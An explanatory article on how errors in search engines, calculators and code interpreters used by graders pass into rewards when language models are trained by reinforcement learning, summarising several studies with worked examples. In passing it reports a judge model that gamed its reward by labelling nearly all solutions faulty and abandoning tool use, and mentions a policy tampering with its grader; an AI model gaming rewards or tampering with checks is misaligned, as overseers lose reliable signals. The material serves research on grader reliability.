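# How errors in web search, calculators and code execution enter the reward in reinforcement learning of language models

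## How a tool becomes part of a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate program or model scores each one, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its mathematics, programming or factual accuracy. In an older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score came from a second model that had learned people's preferences. Many scores now come from a program or model that first consults a tool: a search engine, a calculator, an algebra system (software that manipulates formulas symbolically) or a code interpreter, which runs programs. If the tool returns a wrong result, or none, the score can also be wrong, and the training software still uses it to adjust the weights.

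### From prompt to update

The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any tool calls it makes. The grader is whatever turns a rollout into a number, called the reward.

Take a small problem. A coat costs $80; the shop raises the price by 25 per cent and then cuts the new price by 25 per cent. What does the coat cost now? The right answer is $75, because 80 × 1.25 is 100 and 100 × 0.75 is 75. The tempting wrong answer is $80. Training on this prompt runs as follows:

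1. The training software sends the prompt to the policy.
2. The policy writes a group of rollouts, here eight. Its sampling is partly random, so the rollouts differ: four end in $75 and four in $80.
3. The grader examines each rollout separately.
4. Each rollout receives a reward, here 1 for $75 and 0 for $80.
5. The software compares the rewards and updates the policy's weights.

The comparison matters because a reward of 1 carries little information if every rollout got one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe two common ways to set the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains an additional network to predict the reward, at a considerable cost in memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result is the group-relative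 advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. In the coat example, m is 4/8, or 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so s is also 0.5. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

To find the standard deviation, the calculation above averages the squared deviations over all eight rollouts, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does. Some software divides by seven instead, which gives advantages of about ±0.94. Some variants leave out the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5 here. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that prompt provide no signal for updating the policy.

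The update then makes the text of the four +1 rollouts more probable and that of the four −1 rollouts less probable, within limits that keep the policy from changing too much at once. Standard GRPO applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout. If a rollout reaches $75 through a muddled middle step, that step therefore gets the same positive advantage as the answer.

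The formula contains only rewards, so it cannot account for whether a reward was deserved. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### Why graders call tools

A grader may be a rule-based program, a trained reward model that outputs a score directly, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends a rule-based program wherever the task allows one. A program gives the same response the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model only approximates what it should measure, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Rules usually can't score open-ended helpfulness, so it usually needs one of the other graders.

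All of these graders can need outside help. One reason is that facts change while a model's weights stay fixed. A judge that works from memory may reject a true statement about an election held last month. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early reward model with access to tools. It argues that professional raters turn to search engines and calculators when a question is hard, and that a reward model without these tools has to do the same job with less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes what is now the usual procedure for long factual answers. The grader splits the answer into single claims, retrieves documents with a search engine or other retriever, and has a language model check every claim against them. Search also helps with technical claims. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), a judge of programming answers can look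 up how a library function behaves before it gives a score.

Another reason to give a judge tools is that it can get a long multiplication or a word count wrong, just as the policy can. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes a short program, runs it, reads the output and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for mathematics, where the grader breaks a solution into steps and can run the calculations in a Python interpreter.

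A grader often has to run a program, because reading the code rarely settles whether it works. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the grader as a script. For a programming task, the script extracts the code from the response and runs it against test cases, and for mathematics it extracts the final answer.

A tool-using grader is any grader whose score depends on the output of a search engine, calculator, algebra system or code interpreter. This includes simple programs, such as a rule-based checker that calls an algebra library to test whether "1/2" equals "0.5".

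### Which side makes the call

Policies also call tools, often of the same kind as the grader's, so the two uses are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes Search-R1, a method that trains a policy to alternate between reasoning and searching a fixed collection of documents. Only the policy uses the search engine. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches a stored reference answer. The method also leaves the retrieved passages out of the training calculation so that the policy does not learn to write search results.

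If a bad page misleads such a policy into a wrong answer, the rollout correctly earns 0. The tool caused the wrong answer, but the reward is still accurate. If the grader's own search returns the bad page, the grader may assign the wrong reward to a good attempt.

In many systems, both the policy and the grader use tools. In *E3-TIR* (2026), the policy can search Wikipedia and run Python code, while the grader checks mathematical answers with the math_verify library and scores search tasks by F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. The policy and the grader can also share an environment. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a coding agent that works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. After the agent exits, the training system inserts a hidden test program into the sandbox, runs it and deletes it. The agent never sees the test, which runs in whatever state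 the agent left the sandbox.

### Failure and inaccuracy

A tool failure is a call that returns no usable result, such as a request that times out, a program that crashes or a search that finds no pages. A tool inaccuracy is a call that returns a usable result that is wrong or misleading, such as an outdated article or a number with one digit off. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes nearly the same distinction for models that use tools. In a loud fault the model sees an error message, while in a quiet fault the call succeeds but returns a value with the right form and the wrong content. The broken calculator in *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of a quiet fault, since it receives (2 + 3) × 5 and returns 21 with no sign of an error.

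The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. An empty search counts as a tool failure here, but it may return no error message, and a grader can easily treat "no pages found" as "no evidence exists".

Software can detect most crashes and timeouts, but someone still has to choose the score for a failed call, and zero is the convenient choice. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a feature that the company is phasing out, a Python grader that raises an exception or returns an invalid value yields a grade of 0. The failure then has the same effect on the training update as a wrong answer that scores 0. For the interface for testing graders, OpenAI also lists separate flags for events such as a server error or a refusal by the judging model, so a developer who records them can tell a breakdown from a bad answer.

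### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a reward given to a wrong response, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a right one. In practice, "right" and "wrong" are defined by a trusted check, which is a more reliable and usually more expensive judgement, such as that of an expert who works through the answer by hand.

Suppose a prompt asks for the mayor of a town where a new mayor took office last month. The grader searches and gets a year-old newspaper article that names the predecessor. Based on this article, it gives 1 to a rollout that names the predecessor (a false positive) and 0 to a rollout that names the new mayor (a false negative). If the search had returned nothing, a grader that requires evidence would have given both rollouts 0, which would be a mistake only for the rollout that names the new mayor.

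Suppose the grader for the coat problem is a language model with a calculator, and it mistranslates the problem as 80 × (1 + 0.25 − 0.25). The calculator correctly returns 80 for that expression. The grader then gives false positives to the four rollouts that answered $80 and false negatives to the four that answered $75, so every advantage in the worked group changes sign.

Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the grader rewards, and the false-negative rate as the share of right responses that it rejects. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, which measures how much of the true signal remains when the errors are random. They also point out that the intended reward is a choice. A correct answer that rests on a flawed derivation is a false positive if the developer wants sound reasoning, but not if only the final answer counts. The same applies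 to lucky guesses, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises developers to pick tasks that a model cannot solve by guessing.

### Where an error can enter

The coat example shows why "the tool was wrong" is often not a specific enough diagnosis. Sun and colleagues argue that a tool's output is accurate only if its input is accurate, the surrounding context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) treat the grader as a pipeline and corrupt one stage at a time, for example by adding noise to the extraction step or by leaving a rule out of the grader's copy of the rules. Errors can enter the pipeline of a tool-using grader in six places.

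1. The reference answer. If the answer key for the coat problem lists $80, every later step can work perfectly and $75 still earns nothing. A grader that relies on search may have no key, and then the retrieved pages take over its role.

2. The extraction of the answer. The grader has to find the final answer in a long response. It may pick up the intermediate price of $100, or find nothing because the policy wrote "seventy-five dollars".

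3. The query or code that the grader sends to the tool. The faulty expression 80 × (1 + 0.25 − 0.25) belongs here, as does a search for "mayor" that leaves out which of two towns with the same name the prompt meant. A malformed program usually produces an error message. A well-formed query about the wrong thing produces an ordinary-looking result.

4. The tool's result. The search index is out of date, the calculator rounds too early, or the call times out.

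5. The grader's reading of the result. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the outputs of a code interpreter and a mathematics checker go into a final prompt along with the two texts under comparison, and a language model then picks the better text. That model can misinterpret a correct output or ignore it. Simple programs misread too: OpenAI warns that an exact text comparison can under-reward a response that gives "1" where the reference has "1.0".

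6. The rule that combines results into one number. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two such rules for long factual answers. One builds the reward on the number of claims that the retrieved evidence supports, along with terms for detail and relevance. The other is all-or-nothing and depends on whether the response contradicts the evidence. Imagine a response with ten true claims, and a search that finds no pages for three of them. The first rule credits seven claims. The second finds no contradiction and pays in full. With a false claim in place of a true one, the same empty search would cost the first rule nothing, since the claim deserved no credit, and would let the error through under the second.

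Gupta and Joshi's own map of the training loop also includes tampering, in which a policy with enough access alters the grader or its environment. Tampering can produce a false reward even when all six steps would otherwise have worked.

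## How a grader passes on a tool's mistake

A grader can still score a response correctly when a tool returns a wrong result, because it may ignore the result or have other evidence. The number of tool mistakes that affect the reward therefore depends on the tool and on how closely the grader follows it.

### Inside Themis

Li and colleagues called their early tool-using reward model Themis. The main version is a language model with seven billion parameters, plus an extra output layer that produces a score. It judges an answer in five stages:

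1. Thought: the model writes down whether it needs a tool.
2. Action: it writes the call, for example a city and a date for a weather service.
3. Observation: the result of the call goes into the model's context.
4. Rationale: the model writes a short piece of reasoning about everything gathered so far.
5. Reward: the extra layer turns all of this into one number.

The training loss has a part for the score and a part for the text:

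L_total = L_RM + α [ Σₜ (L_tool(t) + β L_observation(t)) + ω L_rationale ]

L_RM is the ranking loss of an ordinary reward model. For a pair of answers it equals −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores two points higher than the worse one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The other terms, summed over the calls t, train the model to predict the text of its tool calls, the tools' results and the rationales. Setting α to 0 would leave only an ordinary reward model. Li and colleagues set α to 1, and set β and ω to either 0 or 1 to turn their terms off or on.

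No term in this loss depends on whether an observation is true. With β switched on, the model also learns to predict the tool's output word for word, including any errors. Xu and colleagues later left execution results out of the loss for their code-running judge because the judge might otherwise memorise them.

Li and colleagues exposed Themis to some tool failures during training by blanking out 1 per cent of the observations, to imitate a service that is down. They do not describe similar training with results that look normal but are wrong.

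### The falsified weather report

To test whether Themis used its tool results, Li and colleagues changed those results for pairs of answers it had ranked correctly. In their example, the question asks for the weather in New York on a day in June 2023. The weather tool had returned "sunny", and the preferred answer said the same. They changed the result to "raining" and counted the sunny answer as the wrong one. Themis's accuracy fell only marginally, though they give no figure.

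Accuracy here means agreement with the falsified report. Because it barely fell, Themis must usually have marked down answers it had preferred before the report was changed. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that the model bases its decisions on what its tools return, and they are right that a grader gains nothing from tools it ignores. But the actual weather in New York had not changed, so for anyone who trains a policy on these scores, the test also shows that a false tool reading can pass into the reward almost unhindered.

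Themis had no second source, and nobody would expect a language model to remember the weather on a particular date. Its ordinary test could not have exposed the problem either, because Li and colleagues took the correct answers for the weather questions from the weather tool itself and altered them to make the wrong ones. Themis scored 100 per cent on the 158 weather items, so it always agreed with the tool. If the tool had the wrong temperature for some city, the label would contain the same error and the test would count it as a success.

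### When following a tool pays

A small calculation shows when this kind of reliance helps. Suppose a grader gives a yes-or-no verdict. Its tool points to the wrong verdict with probability e. The grader follows the tool with probability f. Otherwise it relies on its own knowledge, and is then right with probability a. It can go wrong by following a wrong tool, or by ignoring the tool and making its own mistake:

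P(wrong verdict) = ef + (1 − f)(1 − a)

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Without a tool, the grader is wrong in 25 per cent of cases.

| Tool is wrong (e) | Verdict is wrong if f = 0.5 | Verdict is wrong if f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

With f = 0.9, a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time cuts the grader's errors by more than half, but one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time increases them. The break-even point is the same in both columns. Subtracting the formula from the unaided error rate, 1 − a, gives a gain of f × [(1 − a) − e]. A tool therefore helps exactly when it is wrong less often than the unaided grader, and f scales the gain or loss.

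If the grader errs equally often on right and wrong responses, J (the share of the true reward signal that remains) is one minus twice the error rate. J is then 0.50 without the tool, 0.77 with the better tool and 0.41 with the worse one, again at f = 0.9.

The formula assumes that a grader that follows its tool gives the right verdict exactly when the tool is right. It also assumes that f is the same whether the tool is right or wrong, and whether or not the grader would have been right unaided. The last assumption is that a grader that ignores its tool does as well as one that never had a tool. Real graders violate all these assumptions to some degree, but the break-even rule is still a useful guide to experiments that compare the same grader with and without search.

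### Search against memory

Li and colleagues got their weakest results with Google Search. They trained Themis both on one kind of tool at a time and on all the tools together, and compared it with a reward model that used the same language model but no tools.

| Training | Themis, Google items | Same model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| One tool at a time | 76.12% | 65.13% |
| All tools together | 64.92% | 72.39% |

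Search helped in the first setting and hurt in the second. Li and colleagues blame the data, which came from diverse sources, especially Reddit, and had overlapping topics that made it hard to learn from. They did not test this explanation. The Google test had only 134 items, so the deficit in the second row is ten answers. A 33-billion-parameter version of Themis, also trained on all tools, reached 73.72 per cent.

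How the items were labeled may also matter. The Google items come from WebGPT Comparisons, a dataset in which people chose between long answers. Accurate search results may not be enough to determine which answer people preferred, whereas the labels for the weather items came from the weather tool itself.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, made a cleaner comparison. Their system, RewardAgent, adds correctness checks to an ordinary reward model:

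r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the ordinary model's score for response y to instruction x, and each aᵢ is the score from one checker. A language model called the router reads the instruction and decides which checkers to run. One checker writes and runs Python scripts to test constraints such as length. Another checks facts. It lists the factual differences between two responses, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and gives each response a score of 0 or 1. Checking only the differences saves many searches.

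Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.0. Suppose the fact checker should give the right response 1 and the wrong one 0, but a bad page reverses the scores. The right response is then 1 point behind instead of 1 point ahead, so it ranks first only if the ordinary reward model scores it more than 1 point above the wrong one.

The fact checker can take its evidence from Google or from the language model's own memory, with everything else unchanged. With GPT-4o mini, switching from memory to Google lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the correct response, from 68.2 to 60.7 per cent. With the weaker Llama3-8B Instruct, it raised accuracy from 52.9 to 55.2 per cent. The break-even rule would predict this pattern, since a model that knows less has more to gain from the same search engine. On RM-Bench, however, search lowered both models' scores by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

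Peng and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text contained noise or irrelevant material, and leave a detailed analysis to later work. Their IFBench results give another reason for caution. IFBench tests whether responses obey constraints such as length and format, so the source of factual evidence should hardly matter. Yet with GPT-4o mini, switching to Google lowered the score on the easiest subset from 78.7 to 68.1 and raised it on the middle subset from 69.2 to 80.5. The router may have sent some of these prompts to the fact checker. If it didn't, the changes reflect variation between runs, which is large enough to account for much of the JudgeBench drop.

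### Where tools helped and where they didn't

The broadest comparison comes from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, in which Findeis, Weers and colleagues added three tools to several existing judges. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether it contains code, and the answers determine which tools run. The fact checker builds on SAFE, an earlier method that checks single claims by web search. The other two tools use a code interpreter, one for programs and one for mathematics. The final prompt for the verdict includes the tools' findings. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides alone.

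The test for long factual answers used pairs of responses, with one to three errors planted in one response of each pair. GPT-4o with the simplest prompt ("select the better" text) picked the response without planted errors 63 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent with the tools. ArenaHard, a more elaborate prompt that has the judge write its own answer first, reached 80 per cent with the tools and 78 per cent without search. The better prompt alone therefore raised accuracy by 15 points, compared with 18 points from adding the tools to the simplest prompt.

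The gains were larger for hard programming problems, where tools raised the ArenaHard judge's score from 38 to 72 per cent. The first figure is below chance because the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's failed programs to the reference solutions, and running the code removed that bias. Results in mathematics were mixed. On difficult school problems, the ArenaHard judge did better without tools than any version with them. On a second dataset, RewardMATH, tools raised the same judge's score from 87.9 to 92.6 per cent.

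On easy programming tasks, agreement fell by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect noise from the code-execution step. A little noise is enough to lower agreement there, because the judges were already right more than 97 per cent of the time, and a tool had to err in fewer than 3 per cent of cases to improve on them. On the long factual answers, the simplest judge was right only 63 per cent of the time, so a tool could help if it erred in fewer than 37 per cent of cases.

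The team also read 30 cases in which the system used tools but still chose the wrong response. All came from tasks the tools weren't designed for, such as general chat and safety. In nine, the system picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, it fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. The search may have worked perfectly in such a case. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

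When the team gave GPT-4o direct access to search and a code interpreter, without the preliminary questions and the final prompt, it did about as well as it had without tools, or worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often stopped following the required output format, so the software could not read a verdict. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer judges may need less guidance.

Findeis and colleagues also tested Themis and found that it agreed with the labels between 48.0 and 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They acknowledge that their set-up may be at fault, and Themis's code tool expects unit tests that their datasets did not contain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Themis's high scores carry over to other data.

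### How closely newer judges follow their evidence

Themis is old and small, so later models might not defer to tools as it did. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with four much newer judges and an incomplete record of replaced internet standards. Each judge had to say whether an answer cited a standard that a later document had replaced. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and one line from the record. For 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

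| Judge | Caught with no record | With the false line | False line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

No judge caught anything with the false line that it had missed unaided. The judges missed 96, 61, 47 and 100 per cent of what they had caught unaided, in the order of the table. These are rough estimates of f when the source is wrong and the judge would otherwise have been right. They come from one type of document and 24 items, and Shah and colleagues decline to rank the judges on so few.

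The warning led three of the judges to again catch most of the errors they had started missing, but it also brought back false alarms. Some test items cited an old standard that was still in force, and for these the record was correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such items with no record, none with the record, and 8 again when the warning was added. The warning seems to have lowered f for correct entries as well as false ones.

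The effect of a tool's mistake also depends on what the tool claims. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The models also received notes that appeared to come from a program analyser. Notes that falsely said a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely said an existing check was missing never lowered accuracy significantly. Liu and Gao explain that models look for the check and find it when told it is missing, but tend not to look when told it is present. If graders behave the same way, a tool's false assurances will lead them to accept more wrong answers than its false alarms will lead them to reject correct ones.

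*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found evidence on the other side. It replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to use, and the judges often ignored the new reference when it contradicted their own answer. When the two agreed, they applied the new reference almost as accurately as the original. Both sets of findings can hold if f is high where a judge has no firm answer of its own, as with the status of an obscure standard, and low where it has one. Such a judge would be less likely to accept a false search result about a famous date, but also less likely to accept a true result that contradicted its own outdated answer.

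The formula can account for this with one value of f for correct results and another for wrong ones. Suppose the grader follows correct results 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones only 50 per cent, with a still at 75 per cent in both cases. A tool that is wrong 30 per cent of the time then gives an error rate of 20.5 per cent instead of 29.5, which is better than having no tool. Such selective doubt reduces errors much more than general caution does, but the warning in Shah and colleagues' experiment produced mainly general caution.

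Noticing a conflict does not guarantee a better verdict either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models that were doing tasks, rather than grading them, by corrupting their tools' results. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted a corrupted result from a code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 per cent of the time and the correct value 64 to 73 per cent of the time.

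### Errors between the tool and the verdict

The e in the formula is larger than the error rate of the search engine or calculator, because a correct result can become misleading on its way to the grader. One cause is the code that converts a tool's result into text. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a search tool for a historical archive that returned at most 20 documents. For the year 1920 it printed "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers that relied on omissions like this one and gave each to three verifying models. The tools worked correctly in every case, but the models accepted all the false answers (90 out of 90) when the original tool text gave no sign of the omissions, and rejected all of them when the text stated the limits.

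Cutting a tool's result short can also cause a grader to score wrongly. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that decide whether an AI agent has put the right value into a tool call. The right value was in an earlier tool result that listed eight entries, but the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters. When the correct entry fell within that limit, the judges scored a right value above a wrong one at least 92 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. When the correct entry was cut off and a wrong one stayed visible, the figure fell to between 40 and 49 per cent. Three of the judges were tested again with the full history, and all three recovered almost completely.

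Ma and colleagues also showed the judges snippets from the history that contained the proposed value, whether or not it was right. Three of the judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two. A grader may similarly accept a wrong answer if it searches for that answer, because some page will usually contain the same words.

The last step is for the grader to interpret the tool's output. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) used GPT-5.4 with chess tools to check commentary on chess games. Experts agreed with this judge in 83 to 94 per cent of cases when it labelled a claim false, but in only 14 to 57 per cent when it accepted one. Some errors occurred even though the tools' output was correct, because the judge chose the wrong tool or evidence or misinterpreted the output.

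If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the grader misreads a tenth of the correct results, following the tool leads to a wrong verdict 19 per cent of the time. At f = 0.9 and a = 0.75, misreading raises the overall error rate from 11.5 to 19.6 per cent. The break-even rule still applies, but the error rate to use in it is 19 per cent.

### Training a grader to call its tools

All of this presupposes that the grader calls a tool in the first place. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used reinforcement learning to teach a grader to do so, which means that the grader was itself the policy during this training. It receives a question and two long answers, and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it names the better answer. The reward is:

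R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the grader picks the answer labelled as better and 0 if it doesn't. R_tool is a bonus for choosing the right kind of tool, such as the paper search for a research question. The sign function is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the grader gets the bonus only when its verdict is correct. With λ at 0.5, the reward is 1.5 for a correct verdict with a suitable tool, 1 for a correct verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

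Hu and colleagues justify both parts of this design by removing each one. The grader stopped searching, guessed and performed worse without the bonus, and it searched far too much without the gate. If all five rollouts in a group reach the wrong verdict, two of them after a suitable search, their rewards without the gate are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The group-relative advantages are then about +1.22 for the two that searched and −0.82 for the rest, so the update reinforces searches that ended in a mistake. With the gate, all five rewards are 0 and the group has no effect.

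The bonus does not depend on whether the search result was true. The verdict label can partly make up for this. In a rollout where the search finds a misleading page, the grader earns 0 if it believes the page and 1.5 if it still picks the right answer, so in principle it can learn to doubt search results. That works only if the labels do not share the tool's errors and misleading pages turn up during training. Hu and colleagues made their labels automatically by having one language model answer each question twice, with and without the document the question was based on, and counting the answer written with the document as better. Since those documents were Wikipedia passages, papers and the like, the grader's searches probably led to supporting evidence most of the time.

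On new questions made in the same way, the grader reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for a tool-free reward model further trained on the same data. On two outside benchmarks, the grader averaged 78.5 per cent and the best tool-free model averaged 78.1 per cent. The grader had a large advantage only on the kind of data it was trained on, although the outside benchmarks may also contain fewer questions that need a search.

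Lazy grading also occurs with code execution. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a judge of programming solutions to write and run tests. At first the reward depended only on the verdict, and 85 per cent of the training solutions were faulty. The judge could earn a high reward by calling nearly every solution faulty, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one. Its reward rose while its accuracy on held-out solutions stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. Xu and colleagues give full credit only for a correct verdict in the required format with clean tool use, which means at most three calls and no error messages. A script that runs without errors but computes the wrong quantity still counts as clean tool use.

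*Beyond the Verdict* gives little reward for a correct "faulty" verdict unless the judge also produces a counterexample (an input on which the solution fails) that holds up when the software runs it. This discourages guessing, but it also makes the reward depend on another tool. If the software wrongly rejects a valid counterexample, the judge gets almost no reward for a correct verdict.

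## Web search in the grader: missing, misleading and irrelevant evidence

A grader that checks facts by web search has to interpret the text it gets back, whereas a calculator returns a number. Checking a fact this way therefore takes several steps between the policy's answer and the reward, and an error at any step can change the score, even if every web page is accurate.

### From an answer to a score

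Researchers built two well-known methods, SAFE and VeriScore, to measure how factual a finished model's long answers are. Others later used them to score answers for training. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Split the answer. A language model goes through it sentence by sentence and writes out every claim that a source could confirm or refute. It also sees up to three sentences before and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name.
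2. Write a query. VeriScore searches for the claim itself. SAFE has a language model write queries, five per claim by default.
3. Retrieve. VeriScore takes up to ten Google results and keeps the title, the link and the snippet, which is the short extract that Google shows for each page. It does not open the pages.
4. Judge. A language model decides whether the results support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into one number.

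If S of an answer's T claims have support, its precision is P = S/T. Precision alone would favour an answer with one safe claim, so VeriScore adds a recall term, R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the typical number of claims for that kind of prompt. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 20, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 16 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 0.67.

The first step, extracting claims, can distort this number. From a text about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best such museums in the world, so one fact counts several times. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number". Three annotators compared claim lists from the two methods and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check,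 which might have removed some of the trivial claims.

Splitting can also lose meaning. One claim was that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Web pages might confirm the title and the reputation separately without confirming that one led to the other.

Annotators found the first search result informative for 35.6 per cent of claims and the last for 13.3 per cent. Evidence was especially hard to find for claims that connect two things. For the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, no snippet mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, so VeriScore counted it as unsupported. Song and colleagues then searched extensively and found no evidence either way.

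The judging step has its own errors. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims on the basis of web search results. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97 per cent of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65 per cent of its rejections. For about a third of the rejected claims, then, the search results did contain support and the language model missed it. (The sample had equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, so the rates for ordinary answers may differ.)

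### Two mistakes by SAFE

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAFE with its own method, BAFE. BAFE first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE runs one Google search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. SAFE runs five searches and reads only the snippets of the top three results from each.

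Their first example is the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it, but SAFE received only isolated snippets, which gave his date of birth, called him an actor and theatre director, and listed some of his films. Some snippets also contained the words "Missing: career plays", Google's note that a page lacks some of the search terms. SAFE rejected the claim. A language model can easily misread this note as a sign that Gasalla had no career in plays.

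The second claim was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, which is true. SAFE's five searches kept returning the same misleading snippet, which read "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA". The 50 nominations were for awards of all kinds, but SAFE concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's single search found a Wikipedia snippet with the correct number.

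Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from 18 biographies. BAFE matched the majority label on 89.3 per cent of the claims and SAFE on 84.5 per cent. FActScore, an older method that relies on a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0 per cent. For instance, FActScore would reject a true statement about a film's director if the page about an actor in the film didn't mention that fact.

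Unlike SAFE, BAFE uses Wikipedia, reads titles and deletes the "Missing" notes, and it also runs fewer searches. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which change helped most. BAFE also has a second check for support, which can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. This should reduce false negatives but may increase false positives, and the agreement rate does not separate the two. Even at 89.3 per cent agreement, BAFE misjudged almost five claims per biography.

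### When the search finds nothing

In many cases the search results lack evidence rather than containing misleading text. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from language models with the search results for each claim. The last two columns below show how two simple rules would treat each group of claims. A support rule credits only claims that the results support, and a contradiction rule credits every claim that the results do not contradict.

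| Search results for the claim | Claims | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support it | 176 (55%) | credit | credit |
| Contradict it | 9 (2.8%) | none | none |
| Do not settle it | 128 (40%) | none | credit |
| Conflict with each other | 7 (2.2%) | none | none |

The support rule credits 55 per cent of the claims, and the contradiction rule credits 95 per cent. The difference is the 128 unsettled claims, and nobody knows how many of them are true. The support rule denies credit to any that are true, while the contradiction rule credits any that are false. VeriScore follows the support rule. Because the search results directly contradicted so few claims, Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into one category, "unsupported".

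Suppose the search finds decisive evidence on a share q₁ of true claims and a share q₂ of false ones, and the grader never misreads it. The support rule then has no false positives and a false-negative rate of 1 − q₁, so J, the share of the true reward signal that remains, equals q₁. The contradiction rule has no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 1 − q₂, so J equals q₂. If the search is equally good at confirming true claims and refuting false ones, the two rules preserve the same share of the signal, though they make opposite errors.

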